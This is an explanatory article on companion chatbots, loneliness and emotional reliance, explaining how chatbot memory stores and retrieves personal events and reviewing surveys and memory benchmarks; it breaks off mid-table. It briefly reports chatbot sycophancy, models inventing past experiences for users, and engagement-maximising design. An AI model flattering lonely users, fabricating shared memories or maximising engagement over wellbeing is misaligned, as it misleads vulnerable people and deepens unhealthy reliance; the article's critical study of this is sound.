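# How AI companion chatbots use remembered personal events when a user is lonely, and the risks of emotional reliance

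## What is a companion chatbot, and what counts as emotional reliance?

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system designed or regularly used for ongoing social and emotional conversation. Replika and Character.AI are dedicated companion apps. A Replika user talks with one character, who plays a friend or, for paying customers, a partner, spouse, sibling or mentor. Character.AI offers a large number of characters, many created by other users. General assistants such as ChatGPT also count as companion chatbots when people regularly talk to them for company.

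In both cases the replies come from a language model, an AI system that generates text in response to the text it receives. The model can process only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. The product's makers add a name, perhaps a face and a voice, and often a long-term memory, which is information about the user that the product stores outside the current conversation and supplies to the model in later ones. With this memory, a chatbot can ask in November about a funeral the user mentioned in September.

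In *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of 58 sources, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) distinguish companion-first systems from assistant-first models, and both from therapeutic chatbots, which deliver a structured mental-health programme. They do this partly to keep evidence about one category from being applied to another. Therapeutic chatbots have the best results for short-term relief of symptoms, but those results are weak evidence about the effects of an evening spent with Replika. In *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026) instead focus on how people use a chatbot, and describe "companion-oriented" use of any conversational AI. That seems the better criterion for questions about loneliness, since someone who tells ChatGPT about a divorce every night is doing much the same thing as a Replika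 user. However, under this criterion, counting companion apps doesn't give the number of companion chatbots or their users.

### From ELIZA to Replika

In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that could hold a typed conversation. It searched each message for keywords and used fixed rules to turn the message into a reply, so a user who typed that she was unhappy might get back a question about her unhappiness. Its crude memory stored some remarks containing the word "my". When a later message contained no keywords, ELIZA replied with a question about whether the earlier remark was related. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *From Reliance to Overreliance* that scripted patterns like these made the limits of such systems easy to detect.

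Microsoft designed XiaoIce to form a more lasting connection with users. Its developers wanted it to be emotionally as well as practically competent, and they measured engagement by the number of turns in a conversation. By that measure, a long conversation counts as a success whether or not the user feels better afterwards. The developers have reported more than 660 million users since its launch, a figure Li and colleagues cite when they call XiaoIce the canonical companion-first design.

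Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, ran a company called Luka that made a chatbot for recommending restaurants. By her account, after a friend died in 2015, she turned the friend's text messages into a chatbot, which helped her remember their conversations and eventually became Replika. This story is Kuyda's own, and it is useful for marketing the app. Luka released Replika in November 2017, and it had two million users within months. By 2025 it had passed 40 million users, though this running total presumably includes many people who tried the app once and left.

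Large language models then removed the need for most scripting. They can hold long, open-ended conversations on any subject and adapt to a user's history when a product supplies it. This also made general assistants plausible companions, unlike chatbots built for a single task such as recommending restaurants.

### Loneliness and how researchers measure it

Loneliness is the gap a person feels between the social connection they want and what they have. Isolation is a lack of social contact, which an outsider could in principle count. A nurse who sees forty people in a shift may be lonely, while someone who lives alone and speaks to a neighbour twice a week may not be. Grief is a response to loss, usually of a particular person, and more company does not bring that person back. A widower can be grieving, lonely and isolated at once, or grieving in a house full of relatives.

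Loneliness is a feeling, so researchers have to ask people about it. They usually use the UCLA Loneliness Scale, whose full version has twenty items such as "How often do you feel that you lack companionship?" Respondents choose an answer ranging from "never" to "always". The items avoid the word "lonely" because some people are reluctant to apply it to themselves. Some items describe connection, such as having people to talk to, and researchers reverse their scores so that a higher number always means more loneliness.

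Many studies shorten or adapt the scale. Liu and colleagues used six items, three about loneliness and three about connection, with answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The connection answers are reversed by subtracting each from 8, so that higher numbers always mean more loneliness. If a respondent marks 6, 5 and 6 on the loneliness items and 3, 2 and 3 on the connection items, the reversed answers are 5, 6 and 5. The average of all six is then 5.5, a rather lonely score. It can't be compared with a total from the twenty-item version, and no agreed cutoff separates lonely people from everyone else. Such scores are good for showing whether one group is lonelier than another, or whether the same people have changed.

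### Reliance, overreliance, dependence and harm

Ruth, an invented user, is sixty-one, and her sister died in March. She starts telling a chatbot about the hospital, the funeral and the things she wishes she had said. Psychologists call this self-disclosure, which means telling another party personal facts, thoughts or feelings. By June she opens the app on most evenings when the flat is too quiet, talks for twenty minutes and goes to bed calmer.

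Ruth now shows emotional reliance, which Nguyen and colleagues define as the extent to which a person turns to an AI for emotional support and help regulating feelings. Nothing is wrong with her. She could rely on a neighbour in the same way, and she still has lunch with her friend Dan on Sundays.

Suppose that by October Ruth checks the app throughout the working day and cannot leave it closed. She no longer tells Dan anything important, because the chatbot is easier to talk to. She asks it whether she is right to be angry with her brother and treats its answer as settled. This is unwise because language models are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Ruth's reliance has become emotional overreliance, which is reliance that is compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the user's autonomy. Her withdrawal from Dan is also substitution,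 in which spending time with or confiding in a chatbot replaces human contact.

Relational harm is damage to a person's wellbeing or human relationships that arises in or through their relationship with the AI. Ruth suffers it if Dan gives up on her after months of short answers. The June version of Ruth could also suffer it without ever relying too much on the chatbot, for example if an update made it respond coldly to a remark about her sister and she was upset for days. Her sorrow over the death itself does not count, however often she describes it to the chatbot, because the chatbot did not cause or deepen it. Nguyen and colleagues applied the same rule when they coded real conversations, and they found signs of overreliance far more often than observable harm.

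Emotional overreliance is hard to define as reliance beyond a certain amount. Research on AI advice has a fairly clear test for overreliance, which is whether a person accepted a wrong answer. Comfort isn't right or wrong in that way, and a limit in minutes or messages would require somebody to decide how much comfort is too much. Nguyen and colleagues therefore look for qualities such as compulsion and exclusivity. This is an improvement, but it still requires judgement. Their fourteen behaviours include sharing one's private life with the AI, which Ruth was already doing in the spring, and they caution that no single behaviour establishes dependence or harm.

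Emotional dependence is the name that several questionnaires give to strong reliance, often including distress when the chatbot is unavailable. Liu and colleagues built their measure from six items, which cover:

- difficulty in controlling use
- distress
- continued use despite perceived harm
- feeling understood
- reliance on the AI for emotional stability
- the displacement of offline communication

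They first labelled the result "pathological" but changed this to "problematic" because the survey could not support a diagnosis and the scale has no clinical threshold. A single score from such a list combines how a person relies on the chatbot with how that reliance has affected them. In June, Ruth would agree that the chatbot understands her, which would raise her score slightly. Whether a finding about "dependence" is also a finding about harm therefore depends on the items in the scale.

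### How many people use chatbots for company or support

The best recent figures for adults come from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a nationally representative survey of 5,119 people in the United States in February 2026. One in ten said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Both uses are more common among younger adults. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that 20% of people aged 18 to 29 seek emotional support from chatbots, compared with 13% of those aged 30 to 49, 4% of those aged 50 to 64, and 2% of those 65 and over. The share who use chatbots for companionship ranges from 7% in the youngest group to 1% in the oldest.

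In the same survey, 44% of adults reported using ChatGPT and only 3% reported using Character.ai. Even if every Character.ai user went there for emotional support, about seven in ten of the people who seek such support from chatbots would be using something else. Pew did not ask about Replika by name, but general assistants probably provide much of the support.

Survey figures for teenagers vary widely. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 conducted in September and October 2025, found that 12% had used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation. *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (Common Sense Media, July 2025) reported that nearly three quarters of the same age group had used AI companions and half did so regularly. Pew's margin of error was 3.3 percentage points, so chance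 cannot explain the gap. Most of it probably comes from the wording, because a teenager who role-played for fun one evening could count as having used an AI companion without ever having gone to a chatbot for support.

A newer survey falls in between. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of those who used AI, 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, or roughly 32% of all the children surveyed. Some of them may not think of this as emotional support. OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a much higher figure from a survey of more than 5,500 students by the Jed Foundation, a mental-health charity. Nearly two thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and for company or in moments of distress. But according to The Jed Foundation's *JED Releases Preliminary Research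 on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the students came from 21 schools and districts already enrolled with the charity, so they do not represent the whole country.

We can be more confident that use is growing. In early 2025, RAND researcher Ryan McBain and colleagues surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 and found that more than one in eight had sought mental health advice from a chatbot, according to Psychiatric News' *More Than One in Eight U.S. Youth Use AI Chatbots*. ICT&Health's *One in five teens use AI for mental health support* reports a rise from 13% to 19.1% between two similar surveys a year apart, the earlier of which appears to be McBain's. In the later survey, more than 40% of users sought such advice at least monthly, and 5.8% did so daily or almost daily.

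There is less evidence from outside the United States. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. In the survey, 33% of respondents had used AI as a companion, and about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. The companion users were lonelier than other respondents, but the great majority of them must also have had a close friend offline, because only about 7% of all respondents had none.

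### What a correlation leaves open

The March 2026 survey by Common Sense Media also found a link between AI use and loneliness. Of the children who used AI daily, 54% felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than monthly or never. These percentages don't show whether chatbots made the children lonely. Children may turn to chatbots because they are already lonely, or something else, such as a move to a new school, may both make them lonely and leave them more time to use AI. Kayla Anderson, who led the Jed Foundation's research, made the same point to OPB about poor mental health among students who use AI in distress. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told OPB that preliminary data from other researchers suggest the influence may run in both directions.

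A randomised trial avoids this by not letting participants choose whether to use a chatbot. Researchers might recruit 400 lonely people and toss a coin to decide whether each one talks to a chatbot every day for a month or keeps a diary instead. The two groups should then start out alike on average in loneliness, age, recent house moves and anything the researchers didn't measure. If the chatbot group is less lonely at the end by more than chance would explain, the likely cause is the difference in what the two groups did.

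The result still applies only to that chatbot, that month and that comparison. The chatbot might do worse if compared with a daily phone call from a friend. The result also wouldn't show which part of the chatbot caused the effect. To measure the effect of memory, researchers would have to give both groups the same chatbot and turn on its memory for only one of them.

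## How does a chatbot remember what a user told it weeks ago?

A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, because chatting with it doesn't change the numbers that training set inside it. When Ruth opens the app in September, the model holds no trace of what she typed about her sister in March. Even within one conversation, the software has to send the model the earlier messages along with each new one. Anything from weeks ago has to come from long-term memory, which the software adds to the context window before the model replies. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026), an article for the law firm ZwillGen, describes an AI that remembers its user as a system designed to read selected notes.

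### Writing the notes

Suppose Ruth types in March, "My sister died on Tuesday. The funeral's on the 20th and I still haven't rung my brother." The software could save the whole message, but many systems instead have a language model extract a fact or write a short summary, such as "User's sister has died. Funeral on 20 March. User has not told her brother." The last sentence is an interpretation, because Ruth's brother may know about the death and be waiting for her call.

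The software then stores the note under Ruth's account with the date of the conversation. By June, a note without that date wouldn't show which "Tuesday" was meant or whether the funeral had already happened.

Designers also have to decide how much conversation each note should cover. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FTA-Mem*, compared several options using a research system they built for long-term emotional support. Their benchmark contained the conversations of 18 users and 1,427 questions about them. They scored the system's answers from 0 to 100 by how closely the words matched a reference answer. The system scored 31.8 with notes extracted from a whole session at a time, apparently because these notes lost details. It scored 37.1 with notes from each pair of turns, and 38.7 with notes from one situation at a time, such as an argument or a plan. The best option produced 6,564 notes,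 or about 365 per user.

### Finding the right note

If the software has only a few notes about a user, it can give the model all of them. With hundreds, it usually selects some, a step called retrieval. A common method uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A separate model produces an embedding for each note and for the user's new message, and the software finds the notes whose embeddings are most similar to the message's.

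Real embeddings usually contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. Each pair of numbers describes an arrow on a sheet of graph paper. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction, regardless of their length:

cosine similarity of a and b = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (length of a × length of b)

The length of a is √(a₁² + a₂²). The similarity is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

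Colin, another invented user, writes "nobody really listens to me", which has the made-up embedding (0.8, 0.6). The software has three notes about him. All the arrows in this example have length 1, so the division does not change the result.

| Stored memory | Embedding | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt ignored at a team meeting | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.6 × 0.28 | 0.936 |
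| Sister rings every Sunday | (0, 1) | 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 | 0.60 |
| Prefers oat milk | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 | 0 |

If the system retrieves only one memory, it retrieves the painful one, because it picks the note closest in meaning to Colin's complaint, and a memory of being ignored is very close. The note about his sister's calls, which is evidence against the complaint, is not passed to the model. Similarity doesn't measure whether that note would suit his emotional need better.

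If the system returns two memories, the model gets both and can mention the sister. In its main setting for emotional-support conversations, FTA-Mem retrieves up to ten memories and leaves out any that score below 0.35. Embedding similarity has a weight of 0.8 in the score, and the remaining 0.2 is for how well the memory matches on time, type of situation, people involved and emotional context.

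This mixture would not change Colin's result if both parts run from 0 to 1. Even with a perfect match on the extra details, the sister's calls would score 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2, or 0.68, while the meeting would score about 0.75 with no match on them. The extra details do help in general, since performance on the benchmark fell from 38.7 to 36.0 when the researchers used embeddings alone.

### Putting notes in the prompt and keeping them current

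The software then adds the chosen notes to the prompt, the text the model receives before it writes. The model may mention a note, let it affect the reply without mentioning it, or ignore it. FTA-Mem puts retrieved notes in chronological order and includes the passages they came from, so the model can compare Ruth's own words with the summary.

A saved note stays the same when the user's circumstances change. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), a speaker named Khemani showed a saved ChatGPT memory about a trip to Bengaluru. Khemani was in San Francisco by then, but the old plan still entered the context window.

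FTA-Mem is designed to prevent this by comparing each new note with similar older ones. A language model labels how they relate, for example as an update, a contradiction or a follow-up. If Ruth later says that she has spoken to her brother, the software can record that she has made the call she was putting off.

Deleting one entry may not erase a fact, because the same fact may remain in an old conversation or in another note. Software that rereads the conversation could then extract it again. In its help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, OpenAI therefore tells users who want to remove something to delete both the saved memory and the chat in which they first shared it.

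### What a stored feeling looks like

Liu, Zhao and colleagues print one of FTA-Mem's notes in full. It comes from an emotional-support conversation dated 25 July 2024, in which the person seeking support talks about friends. These are its main fields:

| Field | What the note contains |
|---|---|
| Summary | The person has friends but feels they are too busy to talk to |
| Fact | The person has a few friends they think they can talk to about their feelings, but feels the friends are too busy with work |
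| Emotion or state | "feeling unable to reach out" |
| Time | A present state, with no known date for the event |
| Evidence | The session and turn in which the person said it |
| Links | Two earlier notes that this one supports, and one later note |

The summary is bleaker than the full fact. It leaves out that the person thinks they could talk to these friends, which is probably the most useful detail for somebody trying to help. It also omits why the friends are unavailable. Six months later, a chatbot that saw only the summary might sympathise about absent friends. With the full fact, it could ask whether work had calmed down.

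The emotion field is also the least certain part of the note. Two annotators checked 100 of the system's notes against the conversations, scoring each part from 0 (wrong or unsupported) to 2 (fully correct). Facts and times both averaged 2.00. Emotion and context averaged 1.48 on the emotional-support benchmark and 1.38 on a more general one, partly because the system sometimes inferred a feeling the person had not stated. These results concern the accuracy of notes and answers, and the researchers did not test whether anyone felt better after a reply that used the notes.

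### Replika and Character.AI

Companies publish much less about their systems than academic researchers do. According to Replika's help pages, the app automatically creates some memories and shows them in a Memory tab, where users can read them, remove them or add their own. These memories can include facts about the user's pets and the people in their life. The help pages also mention a "deeper system" that draws on patterns in the user's whole conversation history, but the company doesn't explain how it works or how the software chooses what to use in a reply.

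Replika recommends that users leave the memory system mostly alone, saying that automatic memory works best and that deletions may affect recall. It also says that upvoting a reply that remembers something correctly helps to reinforce the memory. If Ruth upvotes replies about her sister because they are accurate, she may be strengthening that memory, whether or not she wants to hear about it every evening.

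The notes also last longer than the chat history the user can see. Replika shows only the past four months of messages but says the companion keeps everything it has learned since the beginning. By August, Ruth could no longer scroll back to her messages from March. She could still read a saved memory about the funeral, but she couldn't check it against the original conversation in the app.

Character.AI uses memory more to keep a story consistent. In May 2025, the company extended to all users a feature that lets them type in key information about themselves or a character (Wang, 2025, *Character.AI Enhances User Experience with Chat Memories Feature*). *Character.AI Expands Memory Tools Amid Legal Scrutiny* (Kim, 2026) describes newer tools from May 2026. Story Memory lets users pin messages they want the chatbot to remember, and Facts automatically collects details about characters, such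 as their histories and relationships. A third tool shows what is taking up the chatbot's memory and warns users when it is filling up.

A user who confides in a character might pin a message about the real death of someone close to them, though Kim's examples are plot twists and backstories. *Character.AI files for bankruptcy*, from Tom's Guide, reports that the company filed in October 2026 and is seeking a court-supervised sale, so the system's future is uncertain.

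### ChatGPT's saved memories and "dreaming"

ChatGPT's first memory feature, launched in April 2024, was a list of saved memories. ChatGPT wrote them during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a user asking it to remember a trip to Singapore in July. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) compares using this feature to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else.

In April 2025 OpenAI added the first version of what it calls dreaming, a background process that creates memories from past chats without waiting for the user to ask. It worked alongside the saved list. A new version, announced on 4 June 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*), is meant to work without that list. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the result as a prose profile divided into categories such as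 work, hobbies and travel.

Dreaming also updates memories as time passes. In OpenAI's example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that the user went there in July 2026. The same process ought to help with grief, by making a chatbot less likely to rely on an outdated note and ask how Ruth's sister is getting on in hospital after she has died.

OpenAI tested the memory systems it offered paying users in each year. Its recall test checks whether a reply correctly uses facts the user gave earlier, and its freshness test uses questions whose right answer depends on how much time has passed.

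| Year | System | Recall | Freshness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Saved memories | 41.5% | 9.4% |
| 2025 | Saved memories and first version of dreaming | 67.9% | 52.2% |
| 2026 | New version of dreaming | 82.8% | 75.1% |

The Decoder reports all of these scores except the 9.4%, which comes from AI Tool Briefing's *ChatGPT Memory Just Got a Major Overhaul*, a weaker source. The improvement is large, but the newest system still failed about a quarter of the freshness test. OpenAI's examples of its tests involve camera equipment, travel and food, so the scores are a poor guide to how well ChatGPT recalls a bereavement, and they don't measure whether mentioning it was kind.

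OpenAI calls the new system "improved memory" on its current help page, and some users can switch back to the saved list. Depending on the user's plan and region, ChatGPT can also draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI says ChatGPT searches the user's history for relevant context only when that is likely to improve the answer. The help page doesn't explain how ChatGPT determines relevance, so ChatGPT may not rank memories exactly as in Colin's example.

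Other general assistants have changed in similar ways. Google gave Gemini a memory summary in November 2026 (Davies, 2026, *Google is upgrading Gemini with Memory summary*), and Anthropic has moved Claude's users to a new memory system (Anthropic, *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*).

### What ChatGPT stored about real people

Two studies have looked at memories in chat records that ChatGPT users downloaded and donated to researchers. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined records from 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, and found 2,050 memories belonging to 65 of them. *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, a blog post that Garimella calls a first pass, covers a larger and more international collection of 12,112 memories from 766 users.

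Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT had written 96% of the memories without a request, and Garimella found that it had written 99.4% that way. The first figure comes from searching users' messages for terms such as "remember" and "store". This search could miss requests in other words or languages, but it would have to miss a great many to change the overall result. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* nevertheless describes saved memories as details that users have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember. The company's main help page is more accurate because it adds that ChatGPT may also save useful context itself.

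About 65% of the saved memories in Garimella's collection contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how the user works. Dash and colleagues looked for mental states, including goals and preferences as well as emotions, and found at least one in 52% of memories. Desires appeared in 73% of those memories and emotions in only 14%, so roughly 7% of all the memories recorded an emotion.

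A chatbot might retrieve one of these notes when a user says they are lonely. It records that the user had been "feeling lonely at times, despite having friends and family", and wanted more companionship. Because the note mentions friends and family, the model could ask about them. But "at times" describes a passing state, and the model can't tell from the note when it stopped being true.

More sensitive material was less common. Health information appeared in the memories of 35% of Dash and colleagues' participants, although OpenAI's stated policy was not to store it unless the user asked. Garimella counted 84 highly sensitive memories (0.7%), including some about mental-health crises, trauma and domestic violence. More than a quarter of the users had memories containing identifying information about somebody else, such as a child's name or an ex-partner's behaviour. A grieving or lonely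 person is likely to talk about other people, who have no say in what the chatbot stores.

Garimella also used a language model to assess the memories of each user who had at least three. The model classified 46 of these 577 people, or 8%, as dependent on ChatGPT for mental-health support. This is weak evidence of how many users are dependent, because the classification was based only on short notes that ChatGPT had selected, and nobody asked the users about distress or loss of control.

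The memories were mostly faithful to what people had typed. Dash and colleagues had a language model compare each memory with the user's earlier messages and memories, and it rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased. Another 14% were logical inferences, 5% had weak support and 4% had none, although some in the last group may have come from uploaded files that the model did not have access to. A typical overgeneralization was "User likes Nirvana", saved after someone asked for similar bands. Such errors matter more with feelings, because a chatbot could save a note that the user is a lonely person after one bad evening.

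Both studies examined the older list of separate memories, so their percentages may not hold for the profiles that dreaming produces. These profiles may contain more emotional material, because dreaming can pick up a passing remark about loneliness without any cue to save it. They may also contain less, if organising them around work, hobbies and travel means that a bad week is often left out.

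## Which memories does a chatbot bring up when a user is lonely or grieving?

A search for similar text works best when the user's message resembles the memory that would help, but lonely people's messages often don't. *ES-MemEval* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who feels overwhelmed by a sister's engagement. The user's own earlier break-up explains the feeling, but a search could easily return other conversations about the sister or about weddings. Similarly, Colin's complaint that nobody listens brought back a similar complaint but not his sister's weekly calls. Ruth's message "it's too quiet in here tonight" doesn't resemble a note about Sunday lunch with Dan.

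Some memories reach the model without any search. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), a test of long-term mental health support, uses a memory system based on accounts of how consumer chatbots work, drawn from reverse engineering. According to those accounts, the products give the model stored facts about the user and a short list of dated summaries of recent chats, without searching for the summaries most similar to the user's message. This favours recent topics. If Ruth's last few conversations were about the hospital, the model may receive summaries of them even when she asks for a soup recipe.

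### Matching a memory to a need

Fu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ENPMR-Bench*, tested whether a model can work out what a user needs emotionally and choose a memory to suit. They write the task as:

aₜ₊₁, m = LLM(H, P, M)

The language model is given the conversation so far, ending with the user's latest message (H), the user's profile, including details such as age and occupation (P), and a bank of stored memories (M). It has to choose one memory from the bank (m) and write the chatbot's next reply (aₜ₊₁), which should use that memory.

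The formula doesn't define what makes a memory a good choice, so the researchers worked with human experts on rules based on Maslow's hierarchy of needs, a psychological theory that orders needs from food and rest up to fulfilling one's potential.

| Unmet need | Signs of it | Memories to recall | Test dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physiological | Tiredness, hunger, discomfort | Preferences | 192 |
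| Love and belonging | Loneliness, rejection, not feeling accepted | Relationships | 180 |
| Esteem | Feeling inferior, worrying about others' opinions | Highlights or relationships | 401 |
| Self-actualisation | Feeling lost or without purpose | Goals, powers or highlights | 1,099 |

"Highlights" are moments of recognition or personal breakthrough, and "powers" are things the user is good or bad at. Under these rules, a chatbot should bring up a memory of a relationship when a user is lonely. The rule is based on theory and expert opinion and seems sensible, but Fu and colleagues did not test whether lonely people feel better after hearing about a friend than after hearing about a prize.

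The users in the benchmark are synthetic. A language model expanded short character descriptions into profiles, gave each person ten life themes, such as a career in art, and wrote memories for each theme. GPT-4o then wrote emotional-support dialogues, each built around one target memory. It was told to keep the simulated user from mentioning that memory and to make the dialogue specific enough that a different memory would not fit. The benchmark is in Chinese and contains 11,846 memories and 1,872 dialogues, which average four turns. Fewer than one in ten dialogues are about love and belonging, so the benchmark is a limited test of loneliness.

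### How often models found the right memory

Fu and colleagues first tried ordinary embedding searches over the full memory bank. Each dialogue has one target memory, which the best of four embedding models ranked first in 9.5% of dialogues, in the top three in 23%, in the top five in 31% and in the top ten in 46%. A chatbot that retrieved ten memories would therefore miss the target more than half the time, and when it did retrieve the target, it would still have to pick it out from nine others.

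These figures probably understate how often the search found something useful. A lonely person with two good friends might be glad to be reminded of either, but only one memory can be the target. Annotators who checked a sample mostly agreed that the target was more appropriate than the alternatives, but they didn't have to read the whole bank and choose a memory themselves.

In a second, much easier test, four language models chose from memories on the same topic as the conversation. They still picked a memory of the recommended type only 49% to 53% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step raised this to 58% or 59%. Those instructions also stated the rules, including the one about relationships, so ignorance of the rules can't explain the remaining failures.

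The models chose highlights too often when users were lonely. Reminding lonely people of an award reassures them about their ability, which they may not doubt. The models may have favored highlights partly because the memory bank contains more of them (3,729, compared with 2,324 relationship memories).

Empathy scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, were also lowest for love and belonging in all four models. GPT-4o averaged 3.82 on these dialogues and 4.56 on those about esteem. This weakness evidently persisted even when the models were given step-by-step instructions, because the averages for the four needs, weighted by the number of dialogues, match each model's overall score with those instructions.

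Better memories improved the replies' scores. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V3 across all four needs. GPT-4o scored the replies, and human raters scored a sample of them.

| Where DeepSeek-V3's memory came from | Empathy, GPT-4o | Empathy, human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Best embedding search, full memory bank | 4.38 | not reported |
| Its own choice from memories on the same topic | 4.59 | 4.23 |
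| Its own choice, with step-by-step instructions | 4.66 | 4.42 |
| The target memory, supplied by the researchers | 4.91 | 4.63 |

The gain from 4.59 to 4.91 is modest, and human ratings rose by a similar amount. However, GPT-4o was told which need the user was supposed to have, and its definition of empathy included using personal memories where applicable. The scoring therefore favored replies that followed the researchers' rules. No lonely people took part, and their ratings would have been more convincing.

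### Comfort in the chat, or somebody to talk to

A case from Fu and colleagues shows how a better choice of memory can change a chatbot's reply. Lin Xiao, a fictional artist, has just taken part in a charity photography event in an unfamiliar community. Some of the audience responded coldly to his environmental theme and said art had nothing to do with environmentalism. He tells the chatbot that nobody seems to understand what he is trying to express. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote three replies to him under different conditions.

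When the model chose a memory without guidance, its reply contained sympathy, praise for the user's gift for turning scrap materials into masterpieces, and reassurance that he was not fighting alone, but it didn't name anyone on his side.

When given step-by-step instructions, the chatbot reminded Lin Xiao of a little girl at one of his exhibitions who had asked her mother whether they could use fewer plastic bags. This reply is much better because it answers his complaint that nobody understands with an example from his own life of someone who did, though he can't call her.

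For the last reply, the researchers gave the model the target memory, which was about a Professor Zhang. The model wrote that Zhang believes design should speak to society and appreciates how Lin Xiao combines environmental ideas with visual language. It then suggested that Lin Xiao talk to him.

The girl's question can comfort Lin Xiao while he is reading about it, but Zhang can comfort him after he closes the app and do things a chatbot can't, such as come to the next exhibition. If loneliness is a lack of human connection, a memory that leads to a conversation with Zhang has a better chance of reducing it. Whether it does depends on what happens after the chatbot's reply, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

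Its scoring also does little to separate the two kinds of recall. Responses are scored on whether the user would feel more optimistic, relieved or temporarily distracted from distress. For loneliness, the model's step-by-step instructions are to use memories of relationships to convey that the user is understood and not alone. A chatbot could do that every night by repeating Zhang's praise, without ever suggesting a call.

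Pointing the user to a person also carries risks that you can't see from a memory's type. The instructions for generating relationship memories asked for an even mix of good and bad ones, so a model could match the recommended type by recalling someone who had treated the user badly. Even with Zhang, the reply said he would definitely understand, which the model couldn't know. If he was busy or unsympathetic, Lin Xiao might feel worse. A question such as "Is Dan someone you could ring tonight?" would be safer, because it leaves Ruth free to say that they have fallen out.

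### Does emotional support need memory at all?

A chatbot might also be supportive without remembering anything. Chen and colleagues tested this with 18 simulated users, whose histories averaged 22 sessions over about 15 months. They created each user by combining several real, crowdsourced support conversations from different people. GPT-4o then wrote further events and sessions, which human annotators checked and corrected.

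In the benchmark's conversation test, GPT-4o played the user in 34 scenarios, such as a new problem growing out of an old one. Five language models took turns as the supporter, with either no memory, the user's full history, or the four past sessions that a search ranked most relevant. GPT-4o also rated each conversation from 1 to 5 for long-term memory, personalisation and emotional support.

Without memory, some models invented experiences for the user. GPT-3.5-turbo and Phi-3-Medium scored 2.95 and 2.90 for long-term memory when they had none, which Chen and colleagues attribute largely to plausible inventions. These two also scored higher for emotional support than GPT-4o and Mistral-24B when all four lacked memory. The inventions may have raised those scores too, although the scores alone don't show this. A real user would be more likely to notice that the chatbot was recalling something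 that never happened.

Chen and colleagues conclude that personalisation depends strongly on memory, whereas emotional support is less sensitive to it and can rely partly on general strategies. Their own ratings fit this poorly:

| Model | Personalisation: no memory → full history | Rise | Emotional support: no memory → full history | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 2.79 → 4.58 | 1.79 | 3.26 → 4.58 | 1.32 |
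| Phi-3-Medium | 3.53 → 4.05 | 0.52 | 3.21 → 3.90 | 0.69 |
| Mistral-24B | 2.84 → 4.42 | 1.58 | 2.53 → 4.32 | 1.79 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.79 → 4.74 | 0.95 | 3.32 → 4.68 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.32 → 5.00 | 1.68 | 2.79 → 5.00 | 2.21 |

Support rose more than personalisation in four of the five models. The same four show the same pattern when retrieval replaces the full history.

The scoring instructions define good emotional support as explicitly grounded in the user's experiences and emotions, and they limit generic replies to a score of 3. A reply such as "that sounds exhausting, do you want to tell me about it?" could score no higher, though many people would welcome it. The support ratings were therefore bound to rise with memory, so they don't show that support needs memory more than personalisation does, and they can't settle whether a lonely person needs it.

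GPT-4o's perfect scores are particularly suspect because GPT-4o also wrote much of the users' history, played the users and gave the scores. Human raters also gave top marks to most of the 30 conversations they checked, but all 30 were by Mistral-24B. In a separate measure, Mistral-24B counted how many of the most relevant facts about the user appeared in the replies. GPT-4o's replies included 23% of these facts with no memory and 35% with the full history. A model can evidently score 5 out of 5 for memory while leaving out most of the relevant facts, though a good reply doesn't need to mention them all.

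### What newer tests have found

Both benchmarks tested models that their makers have since replaced. *LifeSide* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and used many more simulated people, 2,000 in all, each with two to three years of history. Each simulated user reveals only some of their thoughts, much as a lonely person might say they are "fine, just tired". The language model that scores the conversation is also given the hidden thoughts, so it can judge whether the chatbot responded to unspoken distress.

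No system scored above 37% for emotional companionship. Most of the models were the smaller, cheaper versions that companies offer, and larger ones might do better. The more interesting result concerns GPT-5-mini, which Wu and colleagues tested with the whole conversation history and then with seven retrieval and memory systems that each gave it only eight records. These are its scores out of 5:

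| Quality of the reply | Whole history | Eight retrieved records |
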